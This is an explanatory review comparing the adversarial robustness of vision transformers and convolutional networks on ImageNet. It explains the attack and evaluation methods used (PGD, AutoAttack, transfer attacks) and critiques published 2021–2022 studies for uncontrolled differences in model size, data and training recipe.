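# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

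## How the two kinds of network differ and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a digital picture to one category from a fixed list. Today's classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings, called parameters, come from training on labelled examples. They are accurate, but anyone who can compute how the output responds to each pixel can usually cause a wrong classification with a change too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A network is robust to the extent that it still gives the right category under such an attack.

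The two dominant network designs process images differently. Convolutional networks (CNNs) apply the same small learned filters at every position of the image. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into patches and pass information among all the patches at once, using an operation called self-attention. In 2021 several groups reported that ViTs withstand adversarial examples better than CNNs. The claim is hard to test because the networks in those comparisons also differed in size and training, and because a robustness score depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it.

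### One image through a ResNet

ImageNet contains 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each image is 150,528 numbers.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, whose 50-layer version (ResNet-50, about 25 million parameters) is a common choice of CNN in robustness studies. Its first layer slides 64 filters over the photograph, two pixels at a time. Each filter has a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each colour, and at each position the layer multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. This gives a 112 by 112 grid with 64 numbers in each cell, each of which depends only on one 7 by 7 window of pixels. A pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window, shrinks the grid to 56 by 56. Sixteen blocks of filters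 follow, none larger than 3 by 3, on grids that measure 56, then 28, 14 and finally 7 cells on a side, while the count of numbers per cell grows from 256 to 2,048. The network therefore combines information from distant parts of the picture only gradually, over many layers. It then averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 remaining cells, and a last layer turns these averages into 1,000 class scores.

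Each block also has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, $y = F(x) + x$, so the filters only have to learn the correction $F(x)$. Kaiming He and colleagues found that without shortcuts, a 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). With shortcuts, the 34-layer network made fewer (25.03% against 27.88%). Transformers also use these shortcuts.

### The same image through a ViT

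In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues built an image classifier without convolution. They used the transformer that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues had introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), changing it as little as possible.

The photograph is divided into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The same learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token. The network adds one extra token at the front, the class token, which brings the total to 197. This token belongs to no patch, and its final state is used to classify the image. The network also adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token according to its place in the sequence, because self-attention alone does not account for where a patch came from. These embeddings carry no information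 about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches had similar embeddings after training.

The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers (12 in the version called ViT-Base, which has 86 million parameters). Each layer first multiplies every token by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for each token. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these enter the attention formula:

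$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a given token, the formula takes the dot product of its query with the keys of all 197 tokens. The softmax function turns the 197 results into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the tokens' values under those weights. Dividing the dot products by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps them from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. Shortcuts again run around both the attention step and this network. The number of tokens and their width stay the same from the first layer to the last, whereas a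 ResNet shrinks its grid.

One attention layer links every pair of positions, while a CNN needs a stack of layers to do so. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that trained ViTs use this ability even in their lowest layers, where some heads spread their weights over most of the image and others stay local. A CNN's filter weights are also fixed after training, whereas a ViT computes its attention weights from the image, so an attacker who changes pixels changes those weights too.

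A ViT also has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a CNN, so it has to learn more from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization, scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size, but matched or beat them after pre-training on 14 to 300 million images. DeiT, a later method, trains ViTs on ImageNet alone with the help of heavy augmentation, meaning strong random changes to the training images. Its small model, DeiT-S, has about 22 million parameters. CNNs have also adopted features from transformers, as in ConvNeXt, a modernized ResNet. From the start, then, ViTs and CNNs have tended to differ in training data and training method as well as in design.

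### What counts as an attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Let $g$ be a classifier with one score $g_k$ per class, and $x$ an image that it correctly puts in class $c$. A second image $z$, with all its values in the valid range from 0 to 1, is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z)\neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

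Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ fixes how to measure the size of a change. Three norms are common. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, use the customary radii:

| Norm | What it measures | Radius on ImageNet | The same budget spread evenly over all 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | the largest change to any single value | 4/255 | 4 of the 255 brightness steps |
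| l2 | the square root of the summed squared changes | 2 | about 1.3 steps |
| l1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 75 | about 0.13 of a step |

An attacker can also use the whole l1 limit to switch 75 values from 0 to 1, which the l-infinity limit forbids. A change of 4/255 to every value is within the l-infinity limit, but its l2 size is about 6, three times the l2 limit. A model that is robust in one norm may therefore not be robust in another. An adversarial patch is restricted to a small region of the image but can change the values there by any amount.

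The choice of radius alone can change the result of a comparison. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with almost the same accuracy on clean images (76.8% and 76.9%), both trained without adversarial examples. At an l-infinity radius of 0.001, the DeiT-S still classified 22.1% of the images correctly and the ResNet-50 17.8%. At 4/255, a radius about 16 times larger, both scored 0%. The transformer led by 4.3 points at the smaller radius, but 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so rounding to the nearest step would erase the attack. At the usual radius of 4/255, the networks need some training against attacks before their robustness can be compared.

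It matters, too, what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack he has the whole network and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack he can only submit images and read off the output. In a transfer attack he lacks access to the target, builds adversarial examples on a network of his own, and relies on their working on the target as well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported 46% accuracy for a network under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. (The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.)

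### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most white-box attacks climb the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step: it moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

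$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct class, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. The projection $\Pi$ pulls any value that has strayed outside the radius back to its edge. PGD-100 is PGD with a hundred steps.

The same attack serves as a defence. Adversarial training attacks the training images on the fly and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

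$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst change $\delta$ an attacker could make to a given image. The outer minimum is over the parameters, which training adjusts to lower the average of these worst cases.

Nobody solves the inner problem exactly. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, and gradient ascent stops at one of them with no proof that it is the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar heights, without outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, though they conceded that isolated ones might exist. This is decent evidence for the networks and small images they used, but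 it doesn't guarantee the same result for others.

A further approximation is to use fewer PGD steps during training, because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pre-trained networks, estimates that training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues used only one step, and Singh and colleagues used two.

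### Why a weak attack flatters a network

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The network fails on an image if the attack finds an adversarial example, but the attack may find none either because none exists or because the attack is poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

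PGD can fail in ways that have nothing to do with robustness. One is a badly chosen fixed step size. Another lies in the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient Croce and Hein write out as

$$\nabla_x\text{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

with $z_i$ the score and $p_i$ the probability of class $i$. When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect and leaves every decision as it was. The network is as easy to fool as before, but PGD has no slope to climb.

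AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's remedy: four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so that nobody has to tune them for each network.

- APGD on cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD uses a different loss, a ratio of differences between scores, which does not change when someone rescales the scores. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
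- FAB, also run against nine target classes, searches for the smallest change that crosses the border into another class.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries. It needs no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components, robust accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, and in 13 cases by more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a published 31.4% to 0%, although its accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy alone was 89.48%. Against another network, Square Attack was stronger than every gradient-based attack in the set, reducing accuracy to 20.44% compared with 32.34% for the best of the others. AutoAttack could also change how defences ranked. One with a published accuracy of 66.9% dropped to 26.93%,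 well below the older network of Mądry and colleagues, which dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

ImageNet networks show the same effect. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 38.70% under PGD-5, 32.26% under PGD-100 and 26.41% under AutoAttack, all at 4/255. Results from a study that stops at five steps are therefore not comparable with results from one that runs AutoAttack. AutoAttack has since become the common measure through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, which more specialized attacks may supplement.

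### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

To learn what the design contributes, an experimenter has to keep the following the same on both sides:

- the number of parameters. Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had set a ResNet-50 with 25 million against a ViT-Base with 86 million;
- the computation per image, which does not follow from the parameter count. Halving the side of the patches gives a ViT four times as many tokens with almost the same parameters;
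- the training data, including any used for pre-training;
- the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the starting point, which may be random weights or a network already trained on clean images;
- augmentation;
- the activation function, the simple nonlinear function between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a kink at zero, and ViTs the smooth GELU;
- the attack during adversarial training, with its norm, radius and number of steps;
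- the attack at test time, along with the test images and their resolution.

Differences in training can change measured robustness considerably. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained the same small ViT architecture twice, first from random weights for 50 epochs with basic augmentation, and later from a pre-trained network for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 31.8% to 44.0%.

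Training every network with the same settings has its own problem, since settings that suit one design may severely weaken the other. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* faults earlier benchmarks for this and tunes the settings separately for each network. Separate tuning is a better guide for someone choosing a network to deploy, but it gives up some control. If the tuned settings differ, part of any remaining gap between the networks may come from the settings and not from attention or convolution.

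## The 2021 claims that transformers resist attacks better

In the spring of 2021, a few months after the first ViTs appeared, several groups tested ViTs and CNNs against adversarial attacks. They mostly used trained networks that other researchers had published. None of these networks had gone through adversarial training, so the results concern only the resistance a network gains from training on ordinary images.

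### A lead at very small radii

Shao, Shi and colleagues made the broadest claim for ViTs in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, posted in March 2021. The results below come from a 2022 revision, which added newer networks such as ConvNeXt. They tested each network as its designers had tuned it, because they thought a common training recipe could favour some designs. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with AutoAttack and with 40-step PGD, at l-infinity radii from 0.001 to 0.01, or about 0.25 to 2.5 brightness steps. In the table, S and B stand for small and base models, and 16 is the patch size.

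| Network | Parameters | Extra pre-training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 0.001 | AutoAttack at 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 87M | none | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 49M | 14M | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87M | 14M | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 22M | none | 77.7% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 87M | none | 81.3% | 20.4% | 0.3% |
| ViT-B/16-Res (hybrid) | 87M | 14M | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% |
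| T2T-ViT-14 (hybrid) | 22M | none | 80.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| T2T-ViT-24 (hybrid) | 64M | none | 82.2% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Swin-S/4 (attention in local windows) | 50M | none | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| SEResNet50 | 28M | none | 75.7% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| VGG16 | 138M | none | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 25M | none | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50-swsl | 26M | 940M | 81.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |

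Shao and colleagues summarize their results as 59.8% accuracy for ViTs against at most 16.7% for CNNs, under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001. The first figure comes from a single network, a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. The second also comes from a single network, VGG16, a CNN design from 2014. SEResNet50, a CNN with a simple form of attention over its channels, scored higher than VGG16, but Shao and colleagues leave it out of their summary.

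Three rows of the table show the same ViT-B architecture trained in different ways. It scored 59.8% with SAM, 39.8% after pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k, and 20.4% as DeiT-B, which uses heavy augmentation and ImageNet alone. The 39.4-point spread is almost as wide as the 43.1-point gap between the two headline figures.

The plain ViTs in the table beat the plain CNNs at a perturbation size of 0.001. At 0.003, most of the ViTs also score close to zero, and at 0.01, still below the usual 4/255, no network reached 1%. Not every transformer has a clear lead even at 0.001. Swin-S, which limits attention to small windows of the image, scored 40.0% under PGD, compared with 28.2% for ResNet50-32x4d, but under AutoAttack Swin-S scored 7.9% and the ResNet scored 13.2%.

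Shao and colleagues also compared guarantees. In randomized smoothing, a classifier votes on many noisy copies of an image. If the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change with an l2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (In practice the shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds with high probability.) At an l2 radius of 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy was 44.8% for DeiT-S, 39.7% for ViT-S, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. These networks had never seen noisy images, so Shao and colleagues put a trained denoiser in front of each. The denoiser worked less well for the ResNets: on noisy images it brought them to 47.8% accuracy and ViT-S to 64.8%. Some of the gap in guarantees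 may therefore be a gap in denoising.

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) also tested MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. It cuts the image into patches like a ViT, but passes information between them through fully connected layers. Under 20-step PGD at 0.3 of a brightness step, ViT-B/16 kept 36.4% accuracy, Mixer-B/16 36.6% and ResNet-50 13.7%. At one full step, the figures were 2.5%, 3.8% and 0.5%. Since Mixer did as well as the ViT, attention is unlikely to be the whole reason for the ViT's lead over the ResNet.

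At the smallest radius, a tenth of a step, Benz and colleagues noticed the opposite order for some networks. The attack succeeded on 44.9% of images against a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone, and on 35.8% against ResNet-50. But their success rate includes images the network misclassified before any attack, which were 20.8% of the total for the ViT and 7.0% for the ResNet. Among images classified correctly at the start, the attack succeeded on about 30% for the ViT and 31% for the ResNet, so the apparent reversal comes from the difference in clean accuracy.

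The l2 results depend more on pre-training. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so a larger average change means a more robust network. The average was 0.371 for ResNet-50, 0.468 for the ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pre-training, and 0.408 (base) and 0.335 (large) for ViTs trained on ImageNet alone. In black-box tests on 100 images, the ViTs were harder to fool than the ResNets. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final label, needed an average change of 3.98 for ViT-B and 1.74 for ResNet-50.

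Benz and colleagues also trained three tiny networks, each with 4.5 to 5 million parameters, to distinguish one image of a vertical stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. The C&W attack needed a change of 12.55 to fool the CNN, 25.06 for a fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT. The CNN's adversarial examples had stripes all over the image, presumably because a CNN responds to a stripe wherever it appears. The three networks are similar in size, but with two training images the test can only suggest why the CNN was easier to fool.

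### Convolutional modules and extra data

The hybrids in Shao and colleagues' table put modules that pick up local structure in front of a transformer. ViT-B/16-Res takes its patches from the output of a ResNet instead of the raw image, and T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens. ViT-B/16-Res had higher clean accuracy than the plain ViT-B/16 (84.0% against 75.7%) but lower robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.001 (27.7% against 39.8%). Shao and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the fine, high-frequency image patterns that such modules learn. Benz and colleagues also found that CNNs rely more on high frequencies than transformers do.

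The evidence is weaker for T2T-ViT. Shao and colleagues report that T2T-ViT-14 scored 35.2 points below ViT-S/16, but ViT-S/16 has more than twice as many parameters and had the extra pre-training. DeiT-S is a closer match because it has 22 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet, and T2T-ViT-14 scored 17.3 points below it. The larger models scored about the same, with T2T-ViT-24 at 20.8% and DeiT-B at 20.4%. The finding also applies only to standard training, since later work found that convolutional stems make adversarially trained ViTs more robust.

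Shao and colleagues also concluded, from tests on CNNs, that pre-training on more clean images does not improve robustness. ResNet50-swsl, pre-trained on 940 million images, scored 8.1% at 0.001, and a similar network pre-trained on 100 million scored 6.5%, while ResNet50-32x4d scored 13.2% without extra data. This is fair evidence about two CNNs that learned from web images by partly supervised methods, but it doesn't establish whether more pre-training data improves the robustness of ViTs.

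Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, examined the role of data more directly. They paired ViTs with ResNets from the Big Transfer (BiT) family, which Google researchers had designed for large-scale pre-training. Both models in each pair had the same pre-training set, which was ImageNet alone, ImageNet-21k (about 13 million images) or Google's internal JFT-300M (300 million). They attacked 1,000 images with eight-step PGD at a radius of one brightness step. Each cell gives the ViT's robust accuracy, then the ResNet's.

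| Pair (parameters) | ImageNet alone | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (86M), ResNet-101x1 (45M) | 14.3%, 2.0% | 10.3%, 10.5% | 5.4%, 8.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (86M), ResNet-50x3 (207M) | 17.2%, 4.8% | 15.9%, 13.0% | 9.5%, 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 (307M), ResNet-101x3 (401M) | 13.0%, 7.3% | 16.2%, 14.4% | 19.7%, 19.5% |
| ViT-L/32 (307M), ResNet-152x4 (965M) | 16.0%, 10.5% | 24.7%, 13.9% | 17.6%, 17.9% |

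With ImageNet alone, the ViT was ahead in every pair, by 5.5 to 12.4 points. With ImageNet-21k, it had a clear lead in only one pair, because a sample of 1,000 images leaves an uncertainty of about two points on each score. With JFT-300M, it had no clear lead in any pair and was behind in the two with a base-size ViT. All four ResNets improved when ImageNet-21k replaced ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' conclusion that more data does not help. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that the two families are equally vulnerable to PGD. Their attack was weak, because it took eight steps of one-eighth of the allowed radius, just enough to reach the limit if every step went in the same direction. The true accuracies of both families are therefore probably lower.

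The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, gave a different ranking, with the ResNet ahead in all eight pairs that had extra pre-training data, in one case by 52.7% to 40.9%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that the ViT's first layer is the reason, because it maps each patch with one large linear operation, which may make a single gradient step line up over a wider area of the image. The ResNets' advantage disappeared when the attacker took several steps, so it is weak evidence of their robustness.

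### Larger radii and attacks that transfer

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, concluded that ViTs offer no more security than CNNs under white-box attack, contrary to Shao and colleagues. They attacked ViTs, BiT models and ordinary ResNets at a radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly. Under both C&W and APGD, every network fell to 0% accuracy on both datasets.

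The findings are compatible. A radius of 0.062 is about 16 brightness steps, four times the usual limit and 62 times the radius at which Shao and colleagues found their largest gap. A test on which every network scores zero cannot rank them. Mahmood and colleagues are right about security, since a defence that fails at 16 steps is of little use, and by Shao and colleagues' own figures ViTs already fail at two and a half. But Mahmood and colleagues' result does not show whether ViTs need slightly larger changes than convolutional networks before they fail.

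Their more original finding is that adversarial examples transfer poorly between ViTs and CNNs. On ImageNet, examples built on a ViT-B/16 fooled a ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time but a ResNet-50 only 44.0%. Examples built on the ResNet-50 fooled a ResNet-152 86.7% of the time but the ViT-B/16 only 23.8%. Benz and colleagues, also at 16 brightness steps, measured success rates of 31.7% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 17.7% in the other direction. In both studies, attacks transferred somewhat better from ViTs to CNNs than the other way. At one brightness step, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found almost no transfer in either direction. Among networks pre-trained on JFT-300M, examples built on a ViT lowered ResNet accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

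Attacks can also transfer poorly between CNNs. Adversarial examples built on a 50-layer BiT model fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time and another BiT model 24.9% of the time. All three models are CNNs, but these rates are about as low as the rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16. BiT models differ from ordinary ResNets in normalization and pre-training, so these differences seem able to limit transfer too.

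Mahmood and colleagues then tried to turn poor transfer into a defence. Their ensemble holds a ViT and a BiT model and picks one at random for each image. An attacker who targets only the ViT would fool the ImageNet ensemble about 63% of the time, which seems to leave about 37% robust accuracy. But an attacker who knows both networks can target them together. The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) moves the image at each step in the direction given by the sign of

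$$G=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x}+\sum_{v}\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

The first sum runs over the CNNs and the second over the ViTs. $L$ is each network's loss, and $\alpha$ is a weight the attacker chooses. SAGA multiplies each ViT's gradient, pixel by pixel, by $\phi_v$, a map computed from that ViT's attention weights and the image. This concentrates the attack on the regions the ViT relies on. SAGA succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images.

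The ensemble did better against black-box attackers. It raised robust accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet under RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels and was allowed 10,000 queries per image. Clean accuracy stayed at 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on ImageNet. Part of the gain in robust accuracy may come from choosing the network at random, because an attack that relies on earlier answers does worse when those answers are inconsistent.

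### Corruptions and natural shifts are a separate matter

"Robustness" in these papers also covers changes not designed to fool the network, such as blur, snow or an unusual drawing style. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) deals almost entirely with this kind. It compares ViTs with BiT models on six ImageNet variants. On ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, ViT-L/16 had an error score of 45.45, compared with 58.27 for BiT-101x3 (lower is better). ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which its creators call natural adversarial examples. ViT-L/16 reached 28.10% accuracy on it, which Paul and Chen report as 4.3 times the accuracy of BiT-101x3.

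The ImageNet-A ratio is doubtful. It implies an accuracy of about 6.5% for the BiT model, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 24.97% for a BiT network with the same size and pre-training data, and 28.12% for the ViT, a ratio of 1.1. Paul and Chen's BiT model seems to have performed below its normal level, since it scored 79% on 1,000 unaltered ImageNet images, compared with its published accuracy of 84.7%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also point out that the way the ImageNet-A photographs were selected puts ResNets at a disadvantage.

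Paul and Chen provide little direct evidence on adversarial attacks. They ran PGD on 100 images at a radius equivalent to 0.001 and found that the loss of ViT-L/16 rose more slowly than that of BiT-101x3. They also compared the frequency content of the perturbations that fool each network. Neither test measures robust accuracy.

Results on corrupted images cannot replace results on attacks, because pre-training data can shift the gap between two models in opposite directions on the two tests. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViT-L/16 with ResNet-101x3. With ImageNet alone, the ViT was less accurate on corrupted images (49.3% vs. 53.4%) but more accurate under PGD (13.0% vs. 7.3%). With JFT-300M, it was more accurate on corrupted images (76.1% vs. 69.2%) and about equal under PGD (19.7% vs. 19.5%).

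### Does "inherently more robust" follow?

Paul and Chen asked whether ViTs could be "inherently more robust" and answered yes. Shao and colleagues wrote of the "intrinsic robustness" of ViTs. Benz and colleagues were more careful, and noted that with publicly available models it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor other than architecture. The studies left the following differences uncontrolled:

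- Shao and colleagues compared ViTs of 22 to 304 million parameters with CNNs of 2 to 138 million. The original ViTs had extra pre-training and most of the CNNs had none. Augmentation and optimizer varied from network to network. The radii ran from 0.26 to 2.6 brightness steps.
- Benz and colleagues compared base and large ViTs, with about 87 and 304 million parameters, with ResNets of about 12 and 25 million. They included ViTs with and without extra pre-training, but all the training recipes were those of the original designers. The radii ran from 0.1 to 3 steps.
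- Bhojanapalli and colleagues equalized the pre-training data within each pair. Sizes and recipes still differed, and they used a single radius of one step.
- Mahmood and colleagues gave the ViTs and BiT models similar pre-training, but the ordinary ResNets had none. Their radii of about 8 and 16 steps were too large to separate the networks.
- Paul and Chen chose models of roughly similar size (305 and 388 million parameters) with the same pre-training data. The ViTs had dropout, a form of regularization, and the Adam optimizer, while the BiT models had neither. Their PGD test used a quarter of a step.

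Neither network size nor pre-training data explains the ViTs' lead. In three of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' four pairs trained only on ImageNet, the ViT was ahead even though the ResNet was larger, and the lead was clearest without any extra data. But the lead vanished when both networks trained on 300 million images, which counts against an advantage inherent to the architecture.

The training recipe plausibly explains much of the lead. In Shao and colleagues' closest match for size and data, DeiT-S, trained with heavy augmentation, scored 30.2% under AutoAttack at 0.001, while ResNet50-32x4d scored 13.2%. When Bai and colleagues made the two recipes more similar, the gap between a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 at that radius was 4.3 points instead of 17. All of these leads are also limited to changes of about one brightness step or less, so they don't show how the families compare at 4/255 after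 adversarial training.

The evidence is firmer that attacks transfer poorly between ViTs and ordinary ResNets. All four studies that tested this found it, using different networks and attacks and radii from one step to 16. The two families therefore tend to fail on different changes to an image, though they could still be equally easy to fool.

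## Comparisons with matched size and training

Bai and colleagues compared the two designs at the usual radius of 4/255 by adversarially training and then attacking a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50, which are close in size (22 and 25 million parameters). The ResNet-50 was less robust than the transformer at first, but equally robust after they changed only its activation function.

### A DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 at 4/255

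Both networks trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, against a one-step attack with a radius of 4/255. The rest of their training setups differed. The ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one step size to all parameters, and its only regularization was weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size to each parameter, along with three forms of heavy augmentation. RandAugment distorts an image at random, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Bai and colleagues phased in the augmentations over the first ten epochs because adversarial training of DeiT-S otherwise collapsed.

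| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD-5 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The ResNet-50 with its usual ReLU trailed DeiT-S by 9.1 percentage points under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the activation function that DeiT-S already used, reduced the difference to 0.01 points, or five of the 50,000 test images. Agreement this close is partly luck, since the choice of test images alone makes each score uncertain by about 0.2 points, and a second training run would probably shift the scores further. But the two networks also stayed within 0.06 points of each other at every length of PGD attack that Bai and colleagues tried.

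The two activation functions are

$$\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \text{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. They look much alike on a graph, but the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of GELU changes gradually. Adversarial training uses these slopes twice, to find the harmful change to the pixels and then to adjust the parameters. Bai and colleagues took the idea of replacing ReLU from earlier work, which had found that its kink weakens adversarial training and that smooth substitutes strengthen it.

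### Which part of the recipe closed the gap

Bai and colleagues conclude that CNNs can be as robust as transformers "if they properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". Their own experiments support this wording poorly. The ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, and with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix it became very unstable and sometimes collapsed. The paper describes no run in which the ResNet-50 had the gradual warm-up that had made adversarial training work for DeiT-S. Only the activation function, GELU, carried over, and it is more a design choice than part of the training recipe because, unlike an optimizer, it remains in the network after training.

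The experiment therefore shows that a convolutional network of this size can be as robust as DeiT-S without attention. It doesn't show that the two designs are equally robust when trained the same way, because the final two models still differed in optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation.

Bai and colleagues also tried the reverse and trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe. Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell to 59.9% and accuracy under PGD-100 to 31.9%. The ResNet-50 with GELU scored 40.27% under the same attack, more than 8 points higher with the same recipe and activation function. This gap doesn't establish that CNNs are more robust, because the recipe handicapped the transformer, just as AdamW had handicapped the ResNet. Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's drop in accuracy to overfitting, since it had lost its augmentation, and to a poor fit between SGD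 and attention layers, whose gradients differ so much in size that no single step size suits them all.

The study has no DeiT-S with ReLU as a control, so it does not show whether the smooth activation function matters as much for a transformer as for a CNN. The adversarial comparison also covers only one transformer and one CNN, with the form of adversarial training that takes the least compute.

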